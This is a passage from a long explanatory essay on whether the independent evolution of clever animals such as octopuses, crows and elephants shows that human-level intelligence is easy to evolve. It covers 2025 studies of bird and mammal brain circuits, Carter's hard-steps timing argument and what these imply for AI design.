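| 2 | 5 × 10^9 to 1 | 2 × 10^15 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^15 to 1 | 7 × 10^20 to 1 |

The mistake matters most in the top row. If all ten other lineages had failed, that would be evidence that complex cognition is rare, but someone who included our own lineage would conclude with great confidence that it is common. The second row shows that one genuine success elsewhere already counts heavily against p = 10^-6, so this conclusion doesn't require every supposed case to be genuine.

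People do make this mistake. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) recounts a debate between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan over whether evolution tends towards intelligence. Mayr pointed out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms had never become intelligent. Sagan replied that they had, since they are our ancestors. Lineweaver objects that Mayr meant the single-celled lineages after they split from ours, and that bacteria have evolved for some 3 billion years since then without developing high intelligence.

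Lineweaver finds the same problem in a well-known graph of vertebrate brain size relative to body size, which rises over 200 million years. Much of the rise is on the human line, and we chose to measure brain size because ours is extreme. A graph of relative nose length would show a similar trend leading up to elephants. Without the human line, most groups on the brain-size graph stay flat, but birds, dolphins, and the hoofed and carnivorous mammals still show an increase, and these are the lineages that can serve as evidence.

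### Many failures are compatible with an easy middle stretch

Mayr also argued from the number of lineages that never evolved intelligence. Of more than 28 phyla, the major divisions of the animal kingdom, he credited only the chordates, which include us, with intelligence. He "doubtfully" added a second phylum because it contains the cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Lineweaver adds that graphs like the one of brain size make unfair comparisons because one line may represent a single species and another many thousands.

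A longer list of failures does lower the estimate of p. But the difficulty of producing clever animals on a planet depends on the chance that at least one lineage gets there, and with n lineages that is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten lineages and p = 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If we divide life more finely and count 10,000 lineages, still with only three successes, the best estimate of p falls to 0.0003, but the chance of at least one success is still 95 percent. The three successes also favour that estimate over p = 10^-6 by more than a million to one. Mayr's count is a good reply to the view that evolution pushes every lineage towards intelligence, but it does little to show that a planet with nervous systems would usually fail to produce a clever animal.

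### Three chances multiplied together

Convergence applies to only part of the path to human intelligence. For a planet that already has life, we can write the chance of human-level intelligence as a product:

P(human-level intelligence) = P(first stretch) × P(middle stretch) × P(last stretch)

Each factor is the chance of completing one stretch, given that the earlier ones were completed. The first stretch runs from early life to nervous systems, since the planet already has life. The clever animals are evidence mainly about the middle factor. Even if that factor is 0.9, the whole product could be 10^-1000, because either of the other two could be that small.

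Each animal is also evidence only about the part of the path after its line split from ours. Shulman and Bostrom put our last common ancestor with elephants at about 100 million years ago and with crows at about 300 million. We share any luck before those dates with them. The octopus line split off much earlier, so of the three, only the octopus is evidence about the beginning of the middle stretch.

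Shulman and Bostrom point out that our total credence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our credences in each particular way it could have been hard. Ruling out one of those ways should lower the total, but by no more than that way contributed. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, and divides the half for Hard Intelligence among the stretches of evolution that might have required extraordinary luck. The next table shows how these credences change if convergence completely rules out the need for such luck on the middle stretch. The starting figures are invented for illustration.

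| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (Non-hard Intelligence) | 50% | 59% |
| First stretch, before nerve cells | 15% | 18% |
| First stretch, in nerve cells and the earliest nervous systems | 5% | 6% |
| Middle stretch | 15% | 0% |
| Last stretch | 15% | 18% |

So an almost conclusive result about the middle stretch raises the probability of Non-hard Intelligence only from 50 to 59 percent. The increase is small because the ratio of 2 × 10^15 compares two values of p, and most of the ways intelligence could have been hard don't involve p.

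According to a University of Cambridge account, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris sees convergence at every major step, from early cells through tissues and sensory systems to tool use. If he is right, many parts of the first stretch also evolved more than once. But Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once, and Conway Morris's list ends at tool use, short of human-level intelligence.

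### Luck that the lineages share

Convergence can also mislead us about the middle stretch itself. Suppose our common ancestor with the octopus had a feature that made brains easy to improve, and that this feature had only a probability q of evolving. Each lineage that inherited it then had a 0.3 chance of becoming clever. We needed the feature ourselves, so under SSA its improbability drops out of the calculation, just as our own lineage did. We should expect about three in ten of these lineages to become clever whether q was one half or 10^-12. Their successes are therefore good evidence of how easily intelligence evolved once the feature existed, but not of how likely the feature was to evolve.

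Some of what the common ancestor passed on is easy to see, such as nerve cells. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but might still miss something subtle that matters. Other inherited features might have had no visible effect until much later. For example, Shulman raises the possibility that the ancestor's brain architecture happened to extend unusually well.

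Shulman and Bostrom describe one way that could have happened. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but in several designs, most of which cannot develop into anything very intelligent. The first design to appear fills the available niches and shuts out the others. Most planets with animals would then have a poor design, while every animal on Earth, including all the clever ones, would have inherited a good one. They add that engineers could conceivably run into similar dead ends, although they can more easily abandon an approach and try another.

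Lineweaver makes the point about shared inheritance most forcefully. He argues that two groups can converge only as far as they have first diverged, and that animals have not diverged much. By his rough count, the lineages that evolved eyes had shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and then been separate for about 500 million, or only about 12 percent of their history. Dolphins and humans both began with a head, a small brain and the same ancient genes for modifying it. Lineweaver compares these genes to a limited set of toggle switches. He would expect some of the thousands of species flipping the same switches to end up with big brains, and he concludes that this is no evidence about life elsewhere that lacks the switches.

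That is a serious objection to predicting intelligent aliens from dolphins. It is weaker against the claim that clever brains evolve easily once a planet has simple nervous systems, because that claim assumes the switches already exist. The 12 percent figure also measures the wrong thing. The shared 3.5 billion years are a problem only if an improbable event that intelligence depended on happened during them, and the length of a period is a poor guide to whether one did.

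Earth's lineages also share any luck in the planet's geology or surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think this kind of luck is unlikely to matter to AI designers, who do not need a stable climate or a lack of meteor impacts to write a program.

### Minds that may not extend to human level

The animals might also have solved a different problem than our ancestors did. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. An octopus or a crow may likewise have a cognitive architecture that produces intelligent behaviour but cannot develop into a human-level mind. In that case, its evolution shows that *some* kind of clever behaviour is easy to produce, but not whether human-level intelligence is.

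This doubt limits how strongly the evidence can favour the view that our kind of cognition was easy to evolve. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the clever animals have the kind of cognition that leads to ours. You think there is a 10 percent chance that they have another kind, which would be equally common whether ours was easy or hard to evolve. Even if ours was hard, three successes in ten would still be fairly likely if the animals had this other kind. The evidence can therefore favour easy over hard by at most about 10 to 1, far less than in the worked example. In general, if r is your confidence that the animals are relevantly like our ancestors, the ratio can't go much above 1/(1 − r).

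A factor of 10 would still have most of the effect. In the table of credences, it would cut the middle stretch from 15 percent to about 2 and raise Non-hard Intelligence to 58 percent instead of 59. The degree of similarity between animal minds and ours therefore matters a great deal if they are probably not very similar, but hardly at all once we are fairly confident that they are. Comparative studies of animal brains bear directly on this similarity.

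Even if independent lineages had evolved completely similar intelligence, that would not show how hard it is to get from there to a technological species. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites tool use in crows and the intelligence of octopuses to argue that the basis for treating human intelligence as a hard step is uncertain. These animals weaken the case for a large gulf between human minds and all others. But they are evidence about how hard it is to evolve something like a crow, and the chance of getting from there to a technological species could still be tiny. The absence of a second technological species is only weak evidence that the chance is tiny, because humans may have suppressed any rivals.

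### What eyes show about hidden inheritance

Biologists have already considered a similar argument about eyes. *The new biology* describes a comprehensive 1977 survey that concluded light-sensing organs had evolved essentially from scratch between 40 and 65 times. On that view, eyes seemed an ideal example of something that evolves easily.

Geneticists then found that these organs had more in common than their anatomy showed. Animal eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins that many phyla share. In the 1990s, researchers discovered that mutations in versions of the same gene, PAX6, which helps control how eyes develop, cause similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans. According to *Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization*, some biologists then called it a "master control gene" and proposed that all animal eyes have a single origin, which would mean that eyes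 had evolved once rather than dozens of times.

Later work supports a position between those extremes. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* explains that PAX6 is older than the eyes of either insects or vertebrates, and that each lineage separately came to use it in building eyes. Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that organs that evolved independently can still depend on genes inherited from a common ancestor. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* adds that insect compound eyes and vertebrate eyes develop from different places in the embryo, which supports several parallel origins from ancestral light-sensing cells.

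Jellyfish can be used to test how much a newly evolved eye relies on older parts. They evolved eyes at least nine times, and *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression* (Picciani, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in three species whose eyes evolved separately. Of 2,682 genes that all three species carry as single copies, only 19 were more active in the eye-bearing tissue of all three than in the tissue of the mouth and stomach. The overlap between the wider gene families was no greater than expected by chance. Yet all three species used opsins and other components of the light-sensing machinery found across animals. Picciani and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the samples were small and included tissue around the eyes. The results suggest that each lineage evolved most of its eye in its own way, around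 a small inherited core.

That core is where luck could hide. If opsins had been a one-in-a-trillion accident, animals would still have evolved eyes many times afterwards, and a biologist who counted the eyes would see nothing amiss. (If intelligent observers could have evolved without sight, opsins are ordinary evidence, like sonar. )

Experiments can test whether an inherited part was necessary. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* reports that flatworms called planarians can regrow their eyes even when experimenters suppress both of their copies of PAX6, the supposed master gene for eyes. This makes PAX6 look less like a lucky break that every eye depends on, though it does not show that planarian eyes could have evolved without the gene.

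A stronger test is to look for the same result in organisms that don't share the inheritance. Warnowiids are single-celled plankton with an organ that closely resembles a camera eye, with a lens and a retina-like body. Hayakawa, Takaku and colleagues (2015), in *Function and Evolutionary Origin of Unicellular Camera-Type Eye Structure*, found that the retina-like body changes shape with the lighting and that a gene for rhodopsin, an opsin-based light sensor, is active in it. Cooney, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of complex organelles in ocelloid-bearing dinoflagellates*, examined 44 more of these cells. The organ evolved independently of animal eyes, and its retina-like body is a modified version of the compartment in which algae carry out photosynthesis. Cooney and colleagues found no rhodopsin activity in most of the cells, and they suggest that leftover photosynthetic machinery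 now senses the light.

If they are right, evolution can make an eye-like organ without using an opsin as its sensor. If the sensor is a rhodopsin after all, whether it evolved independently of animal opsins depends on whether microbial and animal rhodopsins share an ancestor, which *Omega Rhodopsins* describes as still debated. Brains offer no comparable test, because every known nervous system belongs to an animal. No outside group can show whether intelligence needs something that the first animals with nerve cells happened to have.

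### How much this leaves for AI

A gap in the argument from convergence matters for AI only if it might hide a problem that engineers also have to solve. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence from convergence "remains quite significant" for AI if most of the innovations relevant to AI design came after the first nervous systems.

In the table of credences, luck before nerve cells started at 15 percent. If that luck concerned cell chemistry or multicellular bodies, a programmer can ignore it. Luck is more worrying in the nervous system itself and in the middle and last stretches, which together started at 35 percent and fall to about 24 percent after convergence rules out the middle stretch. The fall would be larger for someone who initially gave the middle stretch more credence, and there would be hardly any for someone who already thought the difficulty lay in the last stretch.

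It is debatable whether everything before nerve cells is irrelevant. Shulman and Bostrom cite the AI researcher Shane Legg for the view that engineers could retrace the relevant evolution with far less time and computation, because nervous systems are comparatively recent. But they also cite Baum's argument that the much older organisation of the genome was itself a valuable discovery, because it gave evolution a good way to represent the designs it was searching through. This would matter most to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because a programmer who wants to evolve intelligence has to choose how to encode the candidates. A poor encoding could make the search hopeless even if clever brains evolve easily from real genomes.

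If the evolution of nervous systems depended on luck, that would hinder engineers less than it would hinder evolution on another planet. Shulman points out that animal nervous systems are comparatively easy to study and dissect. If the first neurons contained some improbable trick, every living animal with a nervous system may still have it, and engineers could look for it there instead of waiting for the same accident. They could still fail to recognise it, particularly if it was a general feature of brain organisation with no obvious effect in a worm.

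The last stretch, which accounts for about three quarters of the remaining 24 percent, provides less evidence because humans are the only living species to have completed it.

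## What comparative studies of animal brains have found

Clever animals are good evidence about the middle stretch if their intelligence arose separately from ours and also resembles it. Few animals meet both conditions well, because those whose intelligence arose most independently tend to resemble us least. Octopuses split from our line so long ago that their brains inherited very little from a shared ancestor, but their brains are also the least like ours. Elephant brains have the same basic plan as ours because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Birds lie in between, and biologists have argued about them for more than fifty years.

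### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom based their case mainly on these three kinds of animal. The wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes, so its descendants did not all evolve large brains. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Shulman and Bostrom cite studies of octopus memory, visual communication and tool use. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) adds that octopuses have escaped from aquarium tanks, unscrewed jar lids and carried shells as shields.

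In the best-known experiment on crows, a bird named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. But she was a single bird, and wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, so she may have adapted a skill her species already had rather than worked out the solution from nothing. Other evidence of crows' intelligence is that they pass on patterns of tool use and deceive one another to protect their stores of food.

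Some feats of birds are better evidence of general intelligence than others. Chickadees can keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, but that could be a narrow talent, like a chess program's. Better evidence comes from ravens, which can plan for the future, and from Alex, an African grey parrot who could count and identify objects.

Elephants are much closer relatives of ours. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review of elephants' tool use, number sense, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in mirrors, which argued that elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes. Elephants and humans both inherited a mammalian brain, so elephants are evidence only about how easily intelligence evolves once such a brain exists.

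These observations make it unlikely that complex learning or tool use was the main obstacle to the evolution of human intelligence. But two animals can behave alike for different reasons, and biologists have to compare their brains to find out whether they do.

### The dispute over bird brains

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain in vertebrates. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of nerve cells that humans use for language and reasoning. Birds have nothing that looks like this sheet. Most of their pallium consists of clumps of cells in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge, and a second region, the hyperpallium, lies above it.

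In the first half of the 20th century, neuroanatomists took the missing layers to mean that birds behaved mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began mapping the connections inside pigeon brains. He found circuits in the ridge that closely resembled those of the neocortex. The basic circuit has three stations:

1. Input cells receive signals from the senses through a relay called the thalamus.
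2. Integrator cells combine the information.
3. Output cells send the result to other parts of the brain.

Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and concluded instead that the neocortex and the ridge had evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium.

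If Karten was right, crows and humans inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. It might then have arisen through extraordinary luck, and we could not tell from the intelligence of crows. If Puelles was right, the circuit evolved at least twice, once outside the human lineage.

### The three studies of 2025

Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 compared individual cells, in adult animals and during development, to try to settle the matter.

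In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied chicks, mice and geckos, which are all amniotes (the group made up of mammals, birds and reptiles). At three stages of development, they injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed soon afterwards kept the chemical, so the team could later see where those neurons ended up.

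In the chick's ridge, the input cells formed first, and the last cells to form were not part of the circuit. In the mouse neocortex, other cells form before the input cells, and the integrators form last. In the chick's hyperpallium, when a cell formed did not predict which part of the circuit it would join. The gecko's ridge developed like the chick's, but its upper cortex formed output cells first, more like the mouse's. That last comparison rests on only eight gecko embryos, too few for a statistical test.

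The team then measured which genes were active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early. These included excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The researchers pooled the cells from both species and grouped them by similar gene activity. In four of the six excitatory groups, but none of the four inhibitory groups, more than 85 percent of the cells came from one species. Only one kind of excitatory neuron in the chick clearly resembled any in the mouse. It was most common in the mesopallium, a part of the ridge that the researchers place outside the basic circuit.

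In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024, first circulated as a preprint) made a much larger survey. They compared 91,829 cells from adult chickens and 142,429 from eight stages of development with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly every inhibitory type in the chicken had a counterpart in the mouse. So did several excitatory types in the hippocampus, which sits at the inner edge of the pallium. Elsewhere the excitatory cells had diverged. For example, the main input cells of the chicken's ridge looked more like cells in the part of the mouse brain that processes smell than like the neocortical cells that do the same job.

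*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA where proteins bind to switch genes on. Each type of cell uses its own combination of enhancers. The researchers trained separate deep-learning models on human, mouse and chicken brains to predict from a piece of DNA which type of cell uses it, then gave chicken DNA to the human and mouse models. The predictions matched almost one to one for cells other than neurons, and inhibitory neurons were also very similar across species. Excitatory neurons had diverged more, and their best matches were between the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex and the bird mesopallium.

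### How strong the case for separate origins is

All three studies found that birds and mammals inherited much the same inhibitory neurons but differ more in their excitatory ones. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to resemble each other. They assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in roughly the ancestral way. This assumption has some support, because the circuit of the cerebellum, another part of the brain, forms in the same order across the amniotes they have studied.

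But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that the common ancestor may already have had the circuit. Selection could have preserved it because it was useful, even as the way it developed changed. They consider separate origins a simpler explanation, partly because nobody has described such circuits in amphibians and an early report of them in fish did not hold up. Still, they write that their methods "cannot definitively rule out homology", meaning resemblance through shared ancestry.

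The differences in gene activity are also open to interpretation. These studies date the common ancestor to 320 million years ago, and cells with a shared origin could have diverged greatly since then. But the inhibitory neurons changed much less over the same period, so time alone does not seem to explain why the excitatory neurons differ so much. The excitatory neurons may have arisen separately, or selection may just have constrained them less.

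A result from Zaremba and colleagues shows that similarity can also be misleading. In the chicken brain, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which makes up most of the ridge, grow from different parts of the embryo. Their cells are clearly different before hatching, but by adulthood several types are almost impossible to tell apart. In the most abundant shared type, only 15 genes differed significantly in activity between the two regions. The researchers suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the change. If cells from different parts of the embryo can become nearly identical within one animal, the similarity between Karten's bird and mammal circuits is weaker evidence that both were inherited from a common ancestor.

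The studies disagree about whether chicks have an equivalent of intermediate progenitors, dividing cells that greatly increase the number of neurons in the mammalian neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent and counted this as a further difference from mammals. Zaremba and colleagues, who sampled more cells at more stages, did find one, although it appeared to divide less, so this difference is one of degree.

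Experts have also interpreted the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the studies and helped lead another, said that both men were right. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still describes a long-standing debate over which parts of the pallium correspond in different vertebrates.

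Suppose the three-station circuit was the step that needed extraordinary luck, and you are 80 percent confident that birds evolved theirs separately. The earlier limit of 1/(1 − r) applies again, with r now your confidence in separate origins, so the intelligence of crows can shift the odds against the need for such luck by a factor of at most about 5. For someone who was undecided before 2025, with r at 50 percent, the limit would have been a factor of 2. The new studies strengthen the evidence from birds, but it is still far weaker than it would be if the origins were fully independent.

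The researchers in these studies examined chickens and mice rather than more intelligent animals such as crows and apes, and mostly looked at circuits that process what an animal sees, hears and feels. Clever behaviour probably relies on such circuits, but even if they evolved separately, intelligence may not have.

### What the lineages still share

Even if the circuits of birds and mammals arose separately, they are made of many of the same parts. Inhibitory neurons are the clearest example. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite matching types in turtles, lizards, amphibians and lampreys, which are jawless fish from a very old branch of the vertebrates. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* reports that the forebrain of a cichlid fish also contains cell populations whose gene activity is conserved across all the major vertebrate lineages. If evolving these shared parts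 took extraordinary luck, comparisons among vertebrates can't reveal it. Octopuses can help, because their lineage split from ours before vertebrates existed.

The table sets out what each comparison can test.

| Animal | Common ancestor with us | What we both inherited | What probably arose separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A mammalian brain with a neocortex | Whatever makes an elephant cleverer than an ordinary mammal |
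| Crows | About 300 million years ago | A pallium and most types of inhibitory neuron | Many excitatory neurons, and perhaps the circuits they form |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Nerve cells and some of the genes that build them | A large central brain, and the learning and tool use that depend on it |

The bird and mammal circuits may have ended up alike because few arrangements work well. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues explored this idea by simulating the growth of networks of randomly connected model neurons, 4,000 for the mouse and 8,000 for the chick. They added the neurons in the order that each species follows. Both networks developed similar spontaneous activity despite the different orders. When the researchers shuffled the order among the regions, the networks generally scored lower on a mathematical measure of how random their wiring was. They take this as a sign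 that similar demands shaped both brains. The model can only suggest this, because its random wiring lacks the specific connections that let a real brain recognise food or plan a route.

Tosches thinks there are few ways to make an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates". The qualification matters because vertebrates might keep evolving the same circuit for either of two reasons. It may be one of the few circuits that any intelligent brain could use, which would make it a good guide to intelligence in general. Or vertebrates may all start with the same parts, in which case the similarity is evidence about vertebrates and little else.

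### Insects and other arthropods

Comparing more groups would help to separate those explanations. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that complex brains and cognition evolved independently in vertebrates, in cephalopods such as octopuses and squid, and in arthropods such as insects, spiders and crabs. They say that in each group, complex brains went together with a small set of other traits that let the animals use vision to control targeted movements in three dimensions, and that these traits made further growth in brains and cognition easier.

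Coombs and Trestman reply to commentators who challenged both their starting assumption and their conclusions. Much of the dispute concerns what should count as complexity, and whether the standard favours animals that resemble us. Coombs and Trestman answer that they mean "aggregate" complexity, and that charges of human-centred bias rest on misconceptions. They also argue that convergence has explanatory value, and point to features of nervous system organisation that served as scaffolds for more complex behaviour.

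If they are right, arthropods are another lineage outside our own that evolved complex cognition, though by an easier standard. Shulman and Bostrom put a honeybee's brain at just under a million neurons and a human's at nearly a hundred billion. More lineages meet a lower standard for complex cognition, but their success covers less of the middle stretch. Bees are evidence that a capable small brain evolves easily from a simple nervous system, but much weaker evidence about how easily something like a crow could evolve from there.

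The link with vision and movement also matters, because if complex cognition reliably follows good eyes and precise control of the body, some of the difficulty of producing intelligence lies in evolving those traits. Eyes have evolved many times, which is weak evidence that intelligence is less hard to produce. The scaffold shared by vertebrates, octopuses and insects is more ambiguous. It is another case of convergence if each group evolved it separately, but if they all inherited it from their wormlike ancestor, it is a piece of luck that counting lineages cannot detect.

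### One origin of nerve cells or two

Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. Some biologists now doubt this because of comb jellies, which are soft, transparent sea animals. Comb jellies have nerve cells, but sponges do not. If the comb jellies' line was the first to split from all other animals, either nerve cells evolved twice, or the common ancestor of all animals had them and sponges later lost them.

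The neurobiologist Leonid Moroz has argued that nerve cells evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in other animals. Comb jellies seem to lack several of the chemical messengers that other animals' neurons use, and parts of their nerve net are made of fused cells rather than separate cells that signal across gaps. Critics reply that comb jellies may have lost or modified an inherited system over more than half a billion years, and that their neurons still share some components with ours. Genetic comparisons have also given conflicting results on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first. If sponges did, the case for two origins is much weaker, because a single origin after that split would account for all known nerve cells.

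A second origin of nerve cells would raise the probability of Non-hard Intelligence only slightly. The earlier table of credences initially gave 5 percent to luck in nerve cells and the earliest nervous systems. With the middle stretch already removed, using comb jellies to rule out this possibility entirely would raise the probability of Non-hard Intelligence from 59 to about 63 percent. Even that increase is too large, because comb jellies never evolved anything like a clever brain. They could show that nerve cells are easy to evolve without showing that the resulting nervous systems usually lead to clever brains.

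The two origins would not be fully independent either. Some of the molecules that neurons use to carry signals are older than animals, so both lines would have started with them. But this kind of luck in cell chemistry matters little for AI.

### Whether one extinction helped them all

Lineages that evolved their brains separately can still owe their success to the same event. Older compilations of fossil evidence suggest that the brains of land vertebrates, relative to body size, grew little or not at all during the Mesozoic era, the age of the dinosaurs. The largest relative brain sizes began to increase only after the mass extinction that ended the era, about 66 million years ago. Perhaps dinosaurs and their contemporaries occupied the ways of life in which a large brain would have been an advantage, and the extinction opened these to both birds and mammals. If so, crows and elephants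 owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do.

The catastrophe also had to be the right size. A smaller one might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a larger one might have killed the ancestors of all the clever animals. If only one planet in a million has a suitable catastrophe, then very few planets with animals produce clever ones such as crows, even if many clever species evolve on the planets that do. Under SSA, we would find such a catastrophe in our past however rare it was, and counting the lineages that benefited from it would not tell us how rare such catastrophes are.

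This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Earth's animals to predict how often intelligence evolves elsewhere. But the evidence for it is thin. The compilations are old, and because there was only one such extinction, it is hard to rule out that brains would have begun to grow at about that time anyway.

Octopuses provide a partial check. The extinction also affected the sea, but there is no particular reason to think it freed octopuses from the same competitors. Soft-bodied animals leave few fossils, so we may never know when octopus brains grew. If we set aside crows and elephants and count octopuses as the only success among the ten lineages of the earlier example, the evidence still favours p = 0.3 over p = 10^-6 by 12,000 to 1. This figure assumes that octopus intelligence is relevantly like ours, which is much harder to defend for octopuses than for birds.

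The objection matters less for AI because it concerns the rewards for intelligence, not the difficulty of designing it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection often works against better brains even when they are available. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. These disadvantages could explain a long period without brain growth. A programmer who evolves candidates on a computer can reward intelligence directly, without needing an event like an asteroid impact to make it advantageous.

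### Whether these brains could develop further

Shulman raised the possibility that the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend. Brain studies can also help test this by showing whether different lineages extended the same design or evolved new ones.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, offer a way to think about this. They argue that the important events in the history of cognition were changes in how nervous systems process information, because each change altered what could evolve next. Selection may have favoured a new arrangement only because it was more efficient or harder to damage, and it then happened to make new kinds of cognition possible. They propose five such arrangements:

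- decentralised networks, such as simple nerve nets;
- centralised networks, which bring signals together in one place;
- recurrent networks, in which signals loop back to earlier stages;
- laminated networks, which repeat similar circuits in parallel;
- reflective networks, which can control how information flows through them.

On this account, an animal could make the best possible use of one arrangement and still be unable to reach human-level intelligence without another. The doubt about octopuses and crows then becomes a question of which changes their nervous systems have gone through, and how often other lineages have gone through the same changes, rather than how clever they are. A change that occurred separately in several lineages is unlikely to have been the step that required great luck. But the account is a theory about what evolution could produce, and nobody can rerun a lineage's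 history to see where it would have stopped.

The results from birds are moderately encouraging on this point. The mammalian circuit can be part of a brain with human-level intelligence, because it is part of ours. If birds evolved a similar circuit separately, their brains may have a similar capacity to develop further. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types", so the arrangement evidently doesn't depend on one particular set of excitatory neurons. But the resemblance covers only the main connections among the stations, and a small difference in how the circuits learn could matter more than all these similarities.

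Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Zaremba and colleagues note that other researchers have attributed the intelligence of birds to larger brains for their body size and more densely packed cells, as well as to the circuits. On that account, birds became more intelligent partly by adding brain cells. They might have gone no further because a flying animal can carry only so much weight, and not because of any limit in the circuits. But nobody knows what a bird brain forty times heavier could do.

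Octopuses would be the best test of whether more than one kind of brain can develop this far. According to Quanta Magazine, their cognitive structures look nothing like ours, except that both are made of neurons. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggests that learning how such different structures produce intelligence might reveal constraints that apply to all animals. If octopus brains turned out to process information much as ours do, there would be less doubt about both independence and resemblance. If they turned out to work differently, we would still not know whether such a brain could ever reach human level.

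## What the date of our arrival implies about the number of improbable steps

Comparisons between lineages cover only part of the path to human intelligence, but the date of our arrival is evidence about all of it. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the planet too hot for animals within about another billion years. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983) concluded from dates like these that intelligence rarely evolves, which counts against the premise that the evolutionary argument needs. He also concluded that our ancestors passed through very few steps that were improbable in the time available, which limits the ways the premise could be false.

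### Three timescales

Carter compared three lengths of time:

- the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, about 4 billion years;
- the time for which the Sun can keep the Earth habitable, which he put at about 10 billion years;
- the average time evolution would need to produce such a civilisation on a planet like ours, if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely.

Nobody knows how long intelligence takes to evolve on average. The time it took on Earth and the lifetime of the Sun agree to within a factor of about two, which is surprising because the processes behind them aren't directly related. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

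The average time a civilisation takes to evolve could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. Carter set aside the second possibility because biologists had no way to predict the average time, so it would be a coincidence if it fell close to the lifetime of a star. He rejected a much shorter average because he could think of no reason for us to have arrived so late. If a civilisation usually takes 100 million years to evolve, for example, a wait of 4 billion years is very hard to explain.

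The remaining possibility is that intelligent observers take much longer to evolve, on average, than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets then become uninhabitable before observers evolve. Observers exist only on the rare planets where evolution was fast enough to finish in time, and most of them find that it took a large part of the time available, because finishing much sooner would have required even more luck. A very long average therefore predicts the coincidence we observe. It also implies that civilisations like ours are extremely rare, even if planets like the Earth are common.

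Critics have questioned the assumptions that the Sun and life on Earth developed independently and that nothing delayed our arrival. For example, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* proposes that humans had to wait for the Earth's surface to become suitable for them.

The conclusion also depends on accepting SSA. Suppose someone spreads their credence about the average time evenly over the 100 powers of ten above the Sun's lifetime. Only 1 percent of that credence lies within a factor of ten of the Sun's lifetime, so under SSA a near match remains improbable. Under SIA, if one improbable event is responsible for the long average, an average of a million solar lifetimes gets about a million times less weight, because so few planets then produce observers. Most of the credence therefore moves to averages close to the Sun's lifetime, which is the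 coincidence Carter set aside. So his case for rarity, like the selection effect itself, has force mainly for people who reject SIA.

### Why hard steps look alike

To estimate how many improbable steps led to us, we have to allow for seeing only a history in which every step succeeded. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrated this effect with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials of ten numbers each, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. The person nearly always runs out of time. Hanson calculated the average time each lock takes in the rare cases when all five open within the hour.

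| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
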